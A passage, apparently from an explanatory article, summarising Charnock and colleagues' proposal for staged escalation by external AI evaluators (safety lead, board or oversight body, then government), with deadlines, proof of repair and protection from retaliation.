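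Charnock and colleagues recommend escalating concerns in stages. The evaluator first reports to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who must oversee the response. If the problem is serious or remains unresolved, it goes to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, such as a possible violation of law or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator sends a largely unredacted report to a government body.

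They don't specify exactly when a concern should move up a stage, but the triggers can help decide. An unexplained change to a minor test can stay with the safety lead. A severe risk that the developer refuses to test, or a stated reason that its own records contradict, should go to the board, because the employees answering the evaluator may be the ones who made the decision. The contract should set a deadline for each stage, which might be two days for a model already running inside the company and a month for a gap in next year's test plan.

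Even with deadlines, an evaluator whose engagement has ended may not know whether the developer acted. The evaluator needs the right to see proof of the repair or to return and repeat the test. A report to government is also useful only if an agency has the staff to read it and the power to respond.

Developers may be less willing to invite evaluators who can report to the government. They should find this easier to accept if such reports are limited to severe cases and the recipient is agreed beforehand. Charnock and colleagues would also protect individual evaluators from retaliation by the developer or their own employer if they report serious dangers to the authorities.
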